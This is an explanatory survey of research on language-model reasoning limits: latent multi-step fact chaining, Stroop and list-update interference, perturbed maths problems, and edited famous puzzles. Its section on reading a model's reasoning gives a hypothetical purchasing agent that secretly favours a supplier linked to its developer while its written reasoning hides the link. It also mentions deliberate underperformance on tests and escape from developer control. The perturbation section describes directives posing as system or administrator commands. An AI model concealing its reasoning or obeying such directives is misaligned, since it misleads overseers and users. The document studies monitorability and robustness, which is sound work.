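By January 2026, large commercial models could combine real facts without writing out their reasoning, though not reliably. On questions built like the Tesla one, Gemini 3 Pro was right 60% of the time when the question took two steps and 34% when it took three. On four-step questions, it was at or near chance. GPT-4, from 2023, scored under 10% on two-step questions.

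Gemini's scores come from prompts that included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. The numbers contain no information, but they give the network more tokens to compute with before answering. Without them, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. Written reasoning therefore seems to help both by providing extra computation and by recording partial results, and meaningless text can provide some of that extra computation. The exact scores are somewhat uncertain because Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns thinking off. The testers had to start the model's answer for it, and a little hidden thinking may still have occurred.

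GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can go further. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Rohan Subramani describes giving 24 newly written prompts to Astra and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. He ran each prompt at least 20 times per model, and OpenAI's software reported no thinking tokens in any run. Astra never did worse than Sol.

The most useful prompts form a series. In each, the model has to identify the inventor that Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The longer versions describe Belgrade instead of naming it. One refers to it as the national capital farthest down the Danube, and others also describe the Danube, as the longest river through Ulm or through Einstein's birthplace.

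| Place named in the question | Steps needed | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Each row adds one step to the row above, so each row serves as a control for the next. With 50 runs of each, the difference between 70% and 62% could easily be chance. The drop from 62% to 20% is too large to be chance, and a missing fact is an unlikely explanation because Einstein's birth in Ulm is very well known. Astra seems to be near the limit of how many steps it can do without writing them down.

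This is still a single chain of facts in an informal test, and the model may skip a step, for example by connecting Belgrade directly to the inventor. Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly obscure, compared with two or three for Sol.

The reason for the improvement is unclear. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped layers, and that OpenAI's researchers said they had limited the looping. Subramani suspects that looping gives the model more chances to retrieve facts, which would fit the experiments on small models. But Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, pointed out before the release that making a model larger also lets it do more computation before each token. Settling the question would require training the same model with and without loops.

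### Reading a model's reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, argues that models which think in human language give overseers an unusual opportunity to read their thinking and look for signs of bad intent. This monitoring works best if a model has to write down its reasoning to do anything complicated. If models couldn't combine even two facts without writing, a complicated harmful plan would almost certainly have to appear in the text.

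The best models can take several steps without writing them down when they know the facts well, so the evidence no longer supports that strong version of the argument. The weaker version still holds, because accuracy falls as the chain gets longer, and even Astra failed most of the time on the longest question in the series. Most real tasks also involve more than looking up one fact after another.

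Long tasks don't give complete protection either, because a model can combine latent and written reasoning. As Allen-Zhu points out, a model that takes two steps for each one it writes could reason twice as deeply with the same amount of text. Suppose an AI purchasing agent knows that a supplier belongs to a company, and also that this company owns the agent's developer. It could connect these facts and favour the supplier while its written reasoning discussed only delivery times. An overseer therefore can't rule out a connection just because the model didn't write it down.

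OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that, when prevented from thinking, Astra could do far more tasks than its predecessors could, including some that required an immediate numerical answer. OpenAI has no plans to offer a setting without thinking. But even with thinking on, a monitor can learn less from Astra's reasoning than from Sol's, mostly because Astra tends to write less, and sometimes almost nothing. On most of the tests, the gap narrowed or closed when Astra wrote more. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text, so written reasoning should remain informative on tasks that are too hard to do without it.

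The number of steps a harmful act would take is mostly guesswork. Subramani guesses that a model might need no more than three to deliberately do badly on a test, and a great many to escape its developer's control. Balesni and colleagues suggest measuring oversight directly instead of inferring it from trivia questions. A tester would give an agent realistic tasks in which it could misbehave, have a second model read the agent's reasoning, and measure how much of the misbehaviour the second model catches.

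## Irrelevant, conflicting and false information

Every fact in a two-step question helps with the answer, but real texts often also contain information that suggests a wrong answer, such as an old address a few lines above the new one. Testers add misleading information on purpose to find out whether a model answers from what the text means. This information is a word that names the wrong colour in a colour-word test, and hundreds of outdated values in a list of updates. A question can also rest on an impossible premise, in which case the only correct response is to say so.

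### Naming the colour of a word

Psychologists have used the Stroop task since the 1930s. A person sees the word BLUE in red ink and has to say "red". Reading is so automatic that people slow down, and sometimes they say "blue".

Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, gave this task to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model received an image of a list of one to 40 words and had to either read the words or name their colours. The lists contained only matching colour words, only mismatched ones, a mix of the two, neutral office words, or strings of the letter X. PNAS Nexus published the finished paper in June 2026, so the headlines that month were mostly about models that were already old.

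On the mismatched lists, accuracy fell steeply as the lists got longer. According to TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*, GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly with five words, 57% with ten, 22% with 20 and 15% with 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named 76% correctly with 20 words and 24% with 40. People stay at around 95%, even in tests that last up to an hour.

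The X strings are the most useful control. Both models named their colours almost perfectly, so they could see the colours. PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test* reports that accuracy on the mismatched words in the mixed lists dropped to nearly zero. A model that had lost its place in the list would still sometimes name the right colour by luck, so a score near zero means that it was reading the words instead of naming their colours. Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, gives accuracies of 1% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude on 40-word lists, which may come from the mixed lists.

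Neither model has a separate thinking mode. In September 2025 the researchers ran a smaller test on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and found only slight improvement, but GPT-5 in its thinking mode could write and run a program that did the task flawlessly. Patel told Dolan that code and written reasoning avoid the task, just as a person could cheat by blurring their vision. That objection is fair if the aim is to measure the ability to suppress reading, but answers reached this way are still correct for someone who only needs the colours.

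A text version of the task removes eyesight from the problem altogether. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave 54 open models one word at a time with a written label stating its colour, and compared them with data from about 520 people who had done the ordinary task:

| | Word and colour match | Word and colour conflict | Gave the word as the answer when they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
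| Models | 92.6% | 55.5% | 37.6% |
| People | 97.6% | 92.5% | 4.2% |

The models gave the word itself in about five in six of their errors on conflicting items. All but three of the models answered without thinking. The comparison with people is loose because the people saw real colours, worked against the clock, and did not take the text version.

Size made a large difference. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the conflict caused only about four percentage points more errors than it did in people, a gap that could be chance. These large models are transformers, so the transformer design doesn't prevent a model from ignoring a single word, even though Patel and colleagues regard the Stroop failure as a fundamental limit of transformers. The design might still prevent a model from ignoring 40 words in a row.

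### Finding the latest value in a list

A hospital log records a patient's blood pressure as 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge. The current value is 125, and the two earlier readings are now distractions. Psychologists call it proactive interference when older information makes newer information harder to remember.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, built a much longer version. They used 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "landform", and gave each one between 3 and 400 values in turn. They shuffled the updates for different categories together, then asked the model for the latest value of each. The answer is easy to find in principle, because it is always at the last mention of the category.

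Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of updates:

accuracy ≈ a − b · log₁₀(n)

Here n is the number of updates per category, and a and b depend on the model. If a model scores 90% with 10 updates and 60% with 100, the formula predicts 30% with 1,000. The early updates therefore lower accuracy the most. Accuracy declined more slowly in larger models. Most wrong answers were earlier values of the same category, but models under the heaviest load also began to give values that had never appeared.

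More updates also make the text longer, so length could be the real cause of the errors. To check, Wang and Sun kept the list the same length and changed how many of the 46 categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect when it had to report two and got less than 5% right when it had to report all 46, so length alone can't explain the errors. But reporting more categories also requires a longer answer, which the model has to write with its own earlier answers in its context, and that may add difficulty.

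The researchers then inserted an instruction partway through the list to disregard all previous updates to a category. With 100 updates, this improved accuracy by less than ten points, and the errors now clustered around values just before the instruction. Asking a model to describe the task first didn't help. It could correctly write that the answer was at the very end and still give an older value.

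Accuracy did improve when the researchers inserted a made-up question about the current values, a made-up reply from the assistant, and a new request introducing the remaining updates. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well on 150 updates as it normally did on 30 to 45. Accuracy still fell as the list grew, but the models could evidently ignore much of the old material when the text looked like a finished exchange.

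In three of four pairs of models, the version that could think did no better than the version that couldn't. These tests ended in May 2025, and the thinking models often ran out of room for their answers at around 100 updates, so the results are weak evidence about models that can think for much longer.

#### The first value is easier

In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) added a control that makes it harder to blame the errors on poor searching. They gave 39 models the same kind of list but asked for either the first or the latest value of each category. With three values per category, average accuracy was about 94% on both questions. With 300, it was 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. Every model did better on the first value, whereas people in comparable memory experiments usually have more trouble with the older item.

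A single score, with a maximum of about 188, summarizes each model's accuracy across all the list lengths. OpenAI's o1, which reasons before answering, scored 186.4 on first values but only 22.0 on latest values. A model would score 22 if it were perfect with three values and always wrong with ten or more. That is suspicious, because it's hard to believe that a model able to find the first of 300 values cannot find the last of ten. Such an abrupt failure could come from a misread instruction or a cut-off answer, and the raw replies would show whether it did.

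Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178.4 on first values and 170.3 on latest values, the harder question, where its score was about nine-tenths of the maximum. This result is hard to reconcile with Wang and Sun's suggestion that transformers are inherently weak at resisting interference. Model size predicted performance on latest values in the earlier study but not in the later one.

The comparison with humans is weak. Wang and Sun rely on psychology experiments in which people's recall stopped getting worse after a certain number of updates. Their longest list has 18,400 entries (46 × 400), and nobody could keep track of that by listening. The model has the whole list in front of it, so a fair comparison would be with a person who has a printout and would search it from the bottom up.

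### Seven kinds of disturbance

The Stroop lists and the update lists each apply one kind of disturbance. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) compared seven kinds on the same problems, which can show which kind a given model handles worst. A language model rewrote each of the 100 grade-school mathematics problems behind GSM-Symbolic in many ways, at five levels of severity. Automatic checks then rejected versions that had changed the answer by mistake, leaving 4,473 of 5,673.

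A program measured how much each rewrite had changed the text. If M is the number of characters that match between the two versions and T is their combined length, then

magnitude = 1 − 2M / T

For example, adding 50 characters to a 100-character problem leaves all 100 original characters in place, so M is 100, T is 250, and the magnitude is 0.2. For most kinds of disturbance, this measurement also determined the severity level, so a rewrite that was milder than intended counted as mild.

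Stability is accuracy with more weight on the tests that changed the text most:

stability = Σ (correctness × magnitude) / Σ magnitude

Suppose a model takes three tests with magnitudes of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 and fails only the last. Its accuracy is 67%, but its stability is 0.3 / 0.8, or 37.5%. This measure is weak because it is based on character counts. Inserting "not" into a problem counts as a tiny disturbance, while adding a paragraph of harmless padding counts as a major one. A model therefore gets more credit for handling large edits, even though they aren't necessarily harder.

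The collapse point is the lowest severity level at which a model's accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the undisturbed problems. For o4-mini, which got 98.0% of those right, the threshold is 78.4%. For the much weaker Phi-4-mini, it is 57.8%. Accuracy can recover at the level after the collapse point, so the collapse point is best read alongside the full curve.

The table gives stability as a percentage, except for the first row, which is ordinary accuracy:

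| Disturbance | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Paraphrase | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Spelling errors and other noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| Changed layout | 98.5 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 73.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Padding | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |
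| Unanswerable questions | 69.5 | 66.2 | 70.9 | 76.8 |

Irrelevant sentences hardly affected the two strongest models. A judge model had checked these sentences too, so the result fits the earlier finding that truly irrelevant clauses do little harm. However, GPT-4o mini reached its collapse point at the mildest level of irrelevant material, which an average over all seven rows would not show.

Only conflicting instructions and unanswerable questions pushed all four models past their collapse points.

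#### Conflicting instructions

For these tests, Golsefid left the problem unchanged and added a directive that contradicted it, at one of five levels. The first level was a mild suggestion with a word such as "perhaps", the second a hint to use the wrong operation, the third an explicit order to ignore something, the fourth a command presented as coming from the system, and the fifth a directive presented as having an administrator's authority. O4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash collapsed only at the fifth level, Phi-4-mini at the fourth and GPT-4o mini at the second.

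Whether obeying the directive counts as a reasoning error depends on who wrote it. If a stranger has hidden it in a web page that the model is reading, obeying it is a serious fault. Here the directive was attached to the problem, and the prompt included no instructions for handling it. A customer who asks for a total and then writes "ignore the discount" usually wants the total without the discount. The scores therefore combine how easily a model loses track of the original task with how readily it accepts a user's revised instructions. A tester could separate the two by telling the model in advance that any text after the problem comes from someone it should not obey.

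#### Impossible premises

Suppose a baker makes 12 loaves and sells 15 of them for $3 each. How much money does she take in? Multiplying 15 by $3 gives $45, but a good answer points out that she cannot sell 15 loaves out of 12.

Impossible premises were one of five reasons why a question in Golsefid's last group had no answer. Another model, GPT-4o mini, marked the replies on a scale from 0, for a confident answer, to 1, for clearly identifying the problem. The average marks, as percentages, were:

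| Why the question has no answer | Range across the four models |
|---|---|
| Essential information is missing | 92–95 |
| It cites invented evidence | 78–90 |
| The value isn't yet knowable | 36–74 |
| It concerns something made up | 33–67 |
| Its premise is impossible | 7–47 |

Phi-4-mini scored 47 on problems with impossible premises, and the other three models scored 7 or 8. O4-mini, the strongest at ordinary problems, did no better than GPT-4o mini.

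Unclear instructions do not explain the failure well in this case. The prompt told the models not to invent an answer if a question had a false premise, an impossible scenario or missing information, and to explain the problem briefly instead. They did this almost every time when information was missing. This is probably because a missing number stops the arithmetic, so the model encounters the problem without having to check for one. In the baker question, the arithmetic can be completed, so the model has to check separately whether the story makes sense.

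Phi-4-mini's lead is harder to interpret. The model may have noticed more of the impossible premises, or it may have refused more often. A model that refused everything would score 100% on these questions. Distinguishing the two explanations would require answerable questions with the same instruction about false premises, but the prompt for the ordinary problems did not include that instruction. People should also check the marking, because the judge, GPT-4o mini, had almost always missed the impossible premises itself.

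Some problems with impossible premises still have a correct answer. If a unicorn eats three apples a day, it eats 21 in a week, and a pupil who refused to answer would lose the mark. Golsefid's prompt treats fictional scenarios as grounds for declining to answer, but most word problems don't work that way. Premises that contradict the problem's own numbers, like the baker's, make a cleaner test. Golsefid didn't test any people, so the 7 or 8 can't be compared with a human score.

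### Weak attention, habit or an unclear instruction

A transformer's attention weights add up to one, so giving more weight to some tokens leaves less for the rest. In *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, Gong and Zhang used entropy to measure how widely a model spread these weights during a memory task. The model had to spot when a letter matched the one a given number of places back. Entropy is zero when all the weight is on one token and log n when it is shared equally among n tokens. As the model had to look further back, entropy rose and accuracy fell.

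This would explain why long lists are harder, but not why the models could name the colours of X strings, or why a fake conversation led to many more correct answers on a list that was just as long. If attention were too weak to find the latest value, a more familiar layout shouldn't have fixed that. Chat training offers a better explanation, because it gives models a lot of practice at treating an answered question as finished and very little at following instructions to forget.

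Habit also explains the kind of errors models make. Models have read far more words than they have named colours, and on Stroop tests they mostly err by reading the word instead of naming its colour. Word problems in training nearly always have a numerical answer, so a model that has learned to give a number will usually be right. Patel told Dolan that models could probably learn to handle longer Stroop lists with more training data, though he would not count that as the general control that people have.

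Wording can also change the result a great deal. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a Stroop test that began with the question "What color is the word in this image?", which could refer to the ink or to the word's meaning. The researchers then tried clearer instructions on Qwen2-VL-7B. When told to ignore the written word and give only the ink colour, the model was right 31.1% of the time. A shorter instruction that didn't mention ignoring the word raised this to 60.0%. Mentioning the word may have drawn the model towards it, much as the order to forget drew errors towards the values just before it.

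Clearer wording won't remove the problem entirely, however. Claude 3.5 Sonnet once received a picture of ten colour words printed in mismatched colours, with no instruction. It recognized the Stroop test and listed each word with its colour, but got three of the ten wrong.

The most plausible explanation for the errors on long lists combines attention with habit. As the list grows, the instruction has less influence on the output, and once that influence is too weak, the model does what it was trained to do most often. If so, accuracy should stay high on long lists where the habit gives the right answer. In Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, which reprints the paper's abstract, accuracy stayed excellent on longer lists when the words were shown in the colours they named, and word reading was nearly perfect. The baker's problem is only two sentences long, so length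 can't be the cause there, and the habit of finishing the sum is the better explanation.

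## Changing puzzles the model already knows

Models can also go wrong by repeating a solution they have seen before. Famous puzzles are all over the internet, usually with their answers, so a model that gets one right may have remembered the answer or worked it out. A small edit that makes the puzzle trivial can show which. A model that works out the answer will find the new version easier, while one that relies on memory will tend to give the old answer, which is now wrong.

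When testers change the numbers in a school problem, they try to keep the difficulty the same, but critics can reply that the new sums were harder. That objection doesn't apply when a model solves a hard puzzle but fails an easier version of it.

### The chameleon puzzle

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) edits a puzzle about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. The task is to work out whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour.

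The chameleons can't all become the same colour, and the proof uses the remainders when the three counts are divided by 3. At each meeting, two counts fall by one and the third rises by two. Both changes have the same effect on a remainder. For example, a count of 17 becomes either 16 or 19, and both leave a remainder of 1. Every meeting therefore lowers all three remainders by one, with 0 going round to 2. The remainders start as 1, 0 and 2, so they always stay different. But if all the chameleons were the same colour, the other two counts would both be zero and their remainders would be equal.

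If we change the 13 to 15, the answer is clearly yes, even without using remainders. Each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings all 47 chameleons are maroon.

Gemini 1.5 Pro used remainders anyway and answered no. The starting remainders are now 0, 0 and 2, the same as for an all-maroon island, but the model got the last remainder wrong and ruled that ending out. OpenAI's o1 also used remainders and correctly answered yes, but its argument was incomplete. It showed that the remainders don't rule out an all-maroon island and concluded that one was possible, without giving a sequence of meetings that would produce it. Grading only the final answer would have missed this gap.

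### The same logic with football fans

A model might fail the edited puzzle because it is bad at the easy logic, so the test needs a control. In this control, there are 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans. When fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third team. The question is whether everyone can end up supporting the same team. They can, because each Spurs fan can meet an Arsenal fan and both become Chelsea fans.

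The solution is the same as for 15, 15 and 17 chameleons, but the text no longer looks like a famous puzzle. If a model solves the version with fans but not the one with chameleons, it can do the logic, and the familiar wording probably caused its error.

Besides a set of computer-generated tasks of adjustable length, Malek and colleagues made easy versions of 97 well-known puzzles by hand, changing as little text as possible. They called these "unpuzzles". For 64 of them, they also had a language model rewrite the easy version in a new setting, then checked the result and corrected it where necessary. These are the percentages of correct answers for six of the models:

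| Model | 97 originals | 97 easy versions | 64 originals | 64 easy versions | 64 reworded easy versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

On the full set, all ten models tested did worse on the easy versions, by 13 to 62 percentage points. On the smaller set, all nine models tested did better after the rewording, by 5 to 19 points.

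The researchers chose the problems in a way that exaggerates both gaps. The instructions for editing a puzzle were to check that large models still got the easy version wrong, and to try another edit if they got it right. A rewording stayed in the set only if the model that wrote it could also solve it. The scores are therefore good evidence that familiar wording can mislead a model, but they don't show how often an arbitrary edit would.

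Even after the rewording, o1 failed 41% of the problems, although the answers were meant to be obvious. Either familiar wording causes only some of the failures, or the puzzles were still recognizable in their new settings.

The written solutions are more direct evidence of memorisation. Human annotators searched them for assumptions or steps from the original puzzle. O1 got 39 of the 97 easy versions wrong, and 32 of those wrong solutions contained such assumptions or steps. In 22 of them, o1 reproduced the original solution almost exactly.

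One of the original riddles asks how many ducks there are if one duck has two others ahead of it, one has two others behind it and one is in the middle. Three ducks in a row are enough. In the easy version, there are two ducks in front of a chicken, two behind it and one to its left, so there are five ducks. O1 answered three, and explained that "the chicken" was one duck's nickname.

### Phantom Recall

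*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) made more edits to fewer puzzles, producing 149 variants of 25 originals. The paper uses "phantom recall" to mean confidently giving a remembered solution that no longer fits. The best models were almost perfect on the originals, but on the variants o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. Five small open models scored between 22% and 50%.

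In one well-known riddle, a condemned man has to choose between a room of fires, a room of gunmen and a room of lions that haven't eaten in three years. He should choose the lions, which must be dead. The variant changes three years to three days. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still chose the lions, with the explanation that three days without food would leave the animals dead or too weak to be dangerous. That explanation is false, and seems to be an invented justification for the memorized answer.

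The answer key for this variant is also questionable. It gives the first room as the answer, on the grounds that its fires are in a fireplace, but the variant describes the room as "full of fireplace of raging fires", so a careful reader might consider it unsafe too.

To classify the errors, the researchers divided 50 solutions by the open models into steps and separated each step's premise from its conclusion:

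| Type of step | Premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Logically sound | Right | Right |
| Deductive failure | Right | Wrong |
| Compounded failure | Wrong | Wrong |
| Fortuitous correctness | Wrong | Right |
| Declarative statement | Repeats a clue or an earlier finding | None |

About half of the steps were sound, and deductive and compounded failures together made up roughly 25–35%. The most common faults in the premises were too little evidence and unsupported assumptions. GPT-4o classified the steps and agreed with the human annotators only 71% of the time, so small differences between the categories don't mean much.

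The study also tested a remedy, a prompt that told the model to read the problem twice, solve it step by step and check the answer against the question, without using memorised solutions, outside knowledge or unstated assumptions. The prompt raised the open models' scores by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points. The best of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, went from 49.7% to 56.4%, so it still failed more than two in five variants. Banning outside knowledge may even lower scores on some puzzles, since one requires the model to know that lions can survive for three days without food.

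Mukhopadhyay and colleagues write that models do significantly worse than people on the variants, but give no human score. Their human evaluators marked the models' answers and did not take the test themselves.

### Edited riddles for people and newer models

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested people. They took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that Sunday is his horse's name. In the edited version he rides out on Monday, as expected after a one-night stay.

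Nine models answered each riddle ten times without thinking. A hundred adults each answered six riddles with no time limit. The researchers accepted any answer that made logical sense, even if it wasn't the one they had in mind. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| | Original riddles | Edited riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |
| Average of nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
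| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 |

The models' lead on the originals is not very informative, because the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle and could not do the same for the models. The edited riddles make a better comparison. About 91% of the models' errors on them came from looking for a trick that wasn't there.

To measure memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more closely a model reproduced the rest, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely to solve the edited version. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure raised the odds of solving the original by 43% and lowered the odds of solving the edited version by 24%.

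But memorizing a riddle doesn't make the error inevitable. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word, yet Gemini solved 86% of the edited versions and Claude 35%. Gemini evidently solved some edited riddles even though it had memorized the originals.

The test is somewhat unfair to the models, which had to answer without thinking, while people could think for as long as they wanted. Many of the edited riddles also still end with "How is this possible?" even though nothing needs explaining, as with a man who arrives on Sunday and leaves on Monday. But people saw the same question and were misled much less often. In early 2026, most leading models still had this fault when they answered without thinking.

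Thinking before answering doesn't reliably prevent these errors. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave older models 80 puzzles with trivial solutions. Qwen3-32B solved 68% of them without thinking and 37% with it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 73% to 53%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 66% both ways.

The written thinking shows how a model can reason away from the right answer. In an edited version of Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle, the pair was "permanently infertile" instead of breeding every month, so the number of rabbits never changed. A thinking model concluded that this must mean "temporarily infertile" and gave the usual Fibonacci numbers. Jang and colleagues describe one such pattern, "input distrust", in which the model assumes the text contains a typing or translation error and solves the problem it thinks the user meant.

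### Whether the edit looks like a typing error

It is sometimes reasonable for a model to distrust its input. Only one digit separates 13 chameleons from 15, and someone who types out nearly all of a famous puzzle probably wants the original puzzle solved. Assistants often correct users' mistakes, and users are usually glad of it. Perhaps the models that fail these tests can reason well and are correcting what looks like a typo.

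Some of the edits look like mistakes. In one Phantom Recall variant, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle and "randomly pick the clockwise direction". The expected answer is that they can't collide, because they all go the same way. One model wrote that it was interpreting the phrase as "randomly pick a direction" and gave the standard answer of 3/4. The phrase makes little sense as written, so a human editor might well have made the same correction.

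The football-fan control can't show whether the model was reciting a solution or correcting a supposed error in the puzzle. Rewording should raise scores in either case, because the new version has no famous original for the model to restore. The control shows that the familiar wording matters, but other tests are needed to explain why.

The simplest way to keep a model from treating a change as a mistake is to tell it that the text is correct. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tried this with 158 pairs of simple problems in Chinese, each pair made up of an original and an edited version. One original asks when two cars that start 300 km apart and drive towards each other will meet. In the edited version they drive in opposite directions, so they never meet. Models scored on average 52 percentage points lower on the edited problems than on the originals. Adding a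 guarantee that the problem was correct and an instruction to follow its literal meaning raised the average score on the edited problems by only five points, though o1 gained 11, going from 30% to 41%.

So a suspected typing error seems to explain a small part of the drop. The experiment may underestimate that part, because 32 of the edited problems have no solution, and a model could take "guaranteed to be correct" as a promise that a solution exists. The guarantee also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 82% to 44%, and Yan and colleagues found that models often became too strict about wording. For example, when asked whether a game was fair, they would question the definition of fairness and refuse to answer.

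Jang and colleagues tested three similar hints on Qwen3-32B with edited competition math problems. On one set of problems, its score rose from 30% to between 36% and 43%, depending on the hint, and on another from 31% to between 32% and 41%. The sets had only 34 and 50 problems, so the gains are uncertain, but the model was still wrong more than half the time even with the best hint.

A tester can also check whether the model is working from the edited condition. In one puzzle, four people with supplies need to cross a river, and the edit raises the boat's limit from 100 kg to 300 kg. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added up the weights, got 290 kg and wrote that this was within the limit. It then wrote that they couldn't all go at once "because the boat can only carry 300kg", and answered five crossings instead of one. The model used the new limit, so its wrong answer can't have come from treating 300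 kg as a typing error.

Another check is to make the edit too long to be a typo. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) rewrote the Monty Hall problem this way in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*. In the classic version, one of three doors hides a car and the contestant picks a door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it. Switching to the remaining door wins the car two times out of three.

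In the new version, there is a sheep behind each of the other two doors, and the contestant wants one particular sheep, which belongs to a billionaire who will pay a lot to get it back. The host can't tell the sheep apart. After the contestant picks a door, the host opens another one with a sheep behind it, choosing at random if there are two, and it turns out to be the ordinary sheep. The contestant's door had an equal chance of hiding each of the three things:

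| Behind the contestant's door | Chance that the host shows the ordinary sheep |
|---|---|
| The billionaire's sheep | 1 |
| The ordinary sheep | 0 |
| The car | 1/2 |

The first case is twice as likely as the third to lead to what the contestant saw, so staying wins two times out of three. Several models gave the answer to the classic problem, which is to switch. They can't have been correcting a typing error, because no typing error could add a billionaire and a lost sheep to the story.

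Unlike the chameleon edit, this one doesn't make the problem easy. Many people get the classic version wrong, and Avena and colleagues didn't test any people on the new one, so some of the models' errors may come from ordinary difficulty with probability. The models' accuracy was more than 20% lower on average on disguised versions of other famous paradoxes, where the answer stayed the same, than on the familiar versions. The models that did worst were running without thinking. Some of the stronger models recognised the original problem despite the disguise, so the comparison may understate how much they depend on having seen it before.

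## Making an easy task longer

Anyone who can count the word "the" in one sentence can count it in a whole chapter, but there are many more chances to miss one in the chapter. To measure how well a model handles the extra length, a tester can write a program that generates tasks of any length. One setting adds steps, ideally without making any step harder.

### Counting, logic, apples and travel

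Besides their easy versions of famous puzzles, Malek and colleagues generated four kinds of task:

- **Counting.** The model counts how often each word on a list appears in a paragraph. The program can lengthen the list or the paragraph.
- **Logic.** The model sees a formula built from words such as "and", "or" and "not", and picks which of four sets of true and false values makes it true. The program can nest the formula more deeply.
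- **Proof trees.** These are word problems in which people give away, eat or swap apples. The program can add steps to the solution, or people and sentences that have nothing to do with it.
- **Travel.** The model gets a list of cities, connections and prices, and plans a route that visits a certain number of cities within a budget.

These percentages are from the easiest and hardest settings in each group:

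| Task and setting | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count 1 word, short paragraph | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| Count 6 words, longer paragraph | 95 | 35 | 30 |
| Logic, 4 levels deep | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Logic, 12 levels deep | 35 | 35 | 17 |
| Apples, 1 irrelevant person | 50 | 75 | 58 |
| Apples, 6 irrelevant people and 60 irrelevant sentences | 30 | 35 | 0 |
| Travel, visit 5 of 10 cities | 100 | 90 | 34 |
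| Travel, visit 8 of 20 cities | 75 | 5 | 0 |

Longer counting tasks seem to have almost no effect on o1's accuracy, but it fell below 40% when o1 had to count three or more words in paragraphs over ten times as long. Except for logic, the scores are pass@5, which counts a problem as solved if any of five attempts succeeds and so hides much of the decline. If all the problems were equally hard, R1's 35% on counting would mean that about 8% of its individual attempts were right. Most settings had 20 problems, so small differences between scores mean little.

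In a related task, where the model had to pick the negation of a formula from four options, R1 scored 15% at four levels and 82% at twelve. Random guessing would give 25%. A fault in the marking or the answer format seems more likely than the short formulas being so much harder.

Malek and colleagues say that their tasks become more tedious but not more difficult. That is true of counting words but less true of planning travel, where the number of possible routes grows quickly and the model has to search for one that fits the budget. Models often tried a few routes and then said that no suitable route existed. On logic problems, they looked for quick ways to eliminate options, which works only on small formulas. In both cases, the models failed because they skipped part of the work, not because they made mistakes while doing it.

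### The arithmetic of small errors

In the simplest model of a long task, each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent, and one error ruins the result. The chance of completing n steps is then p^n.

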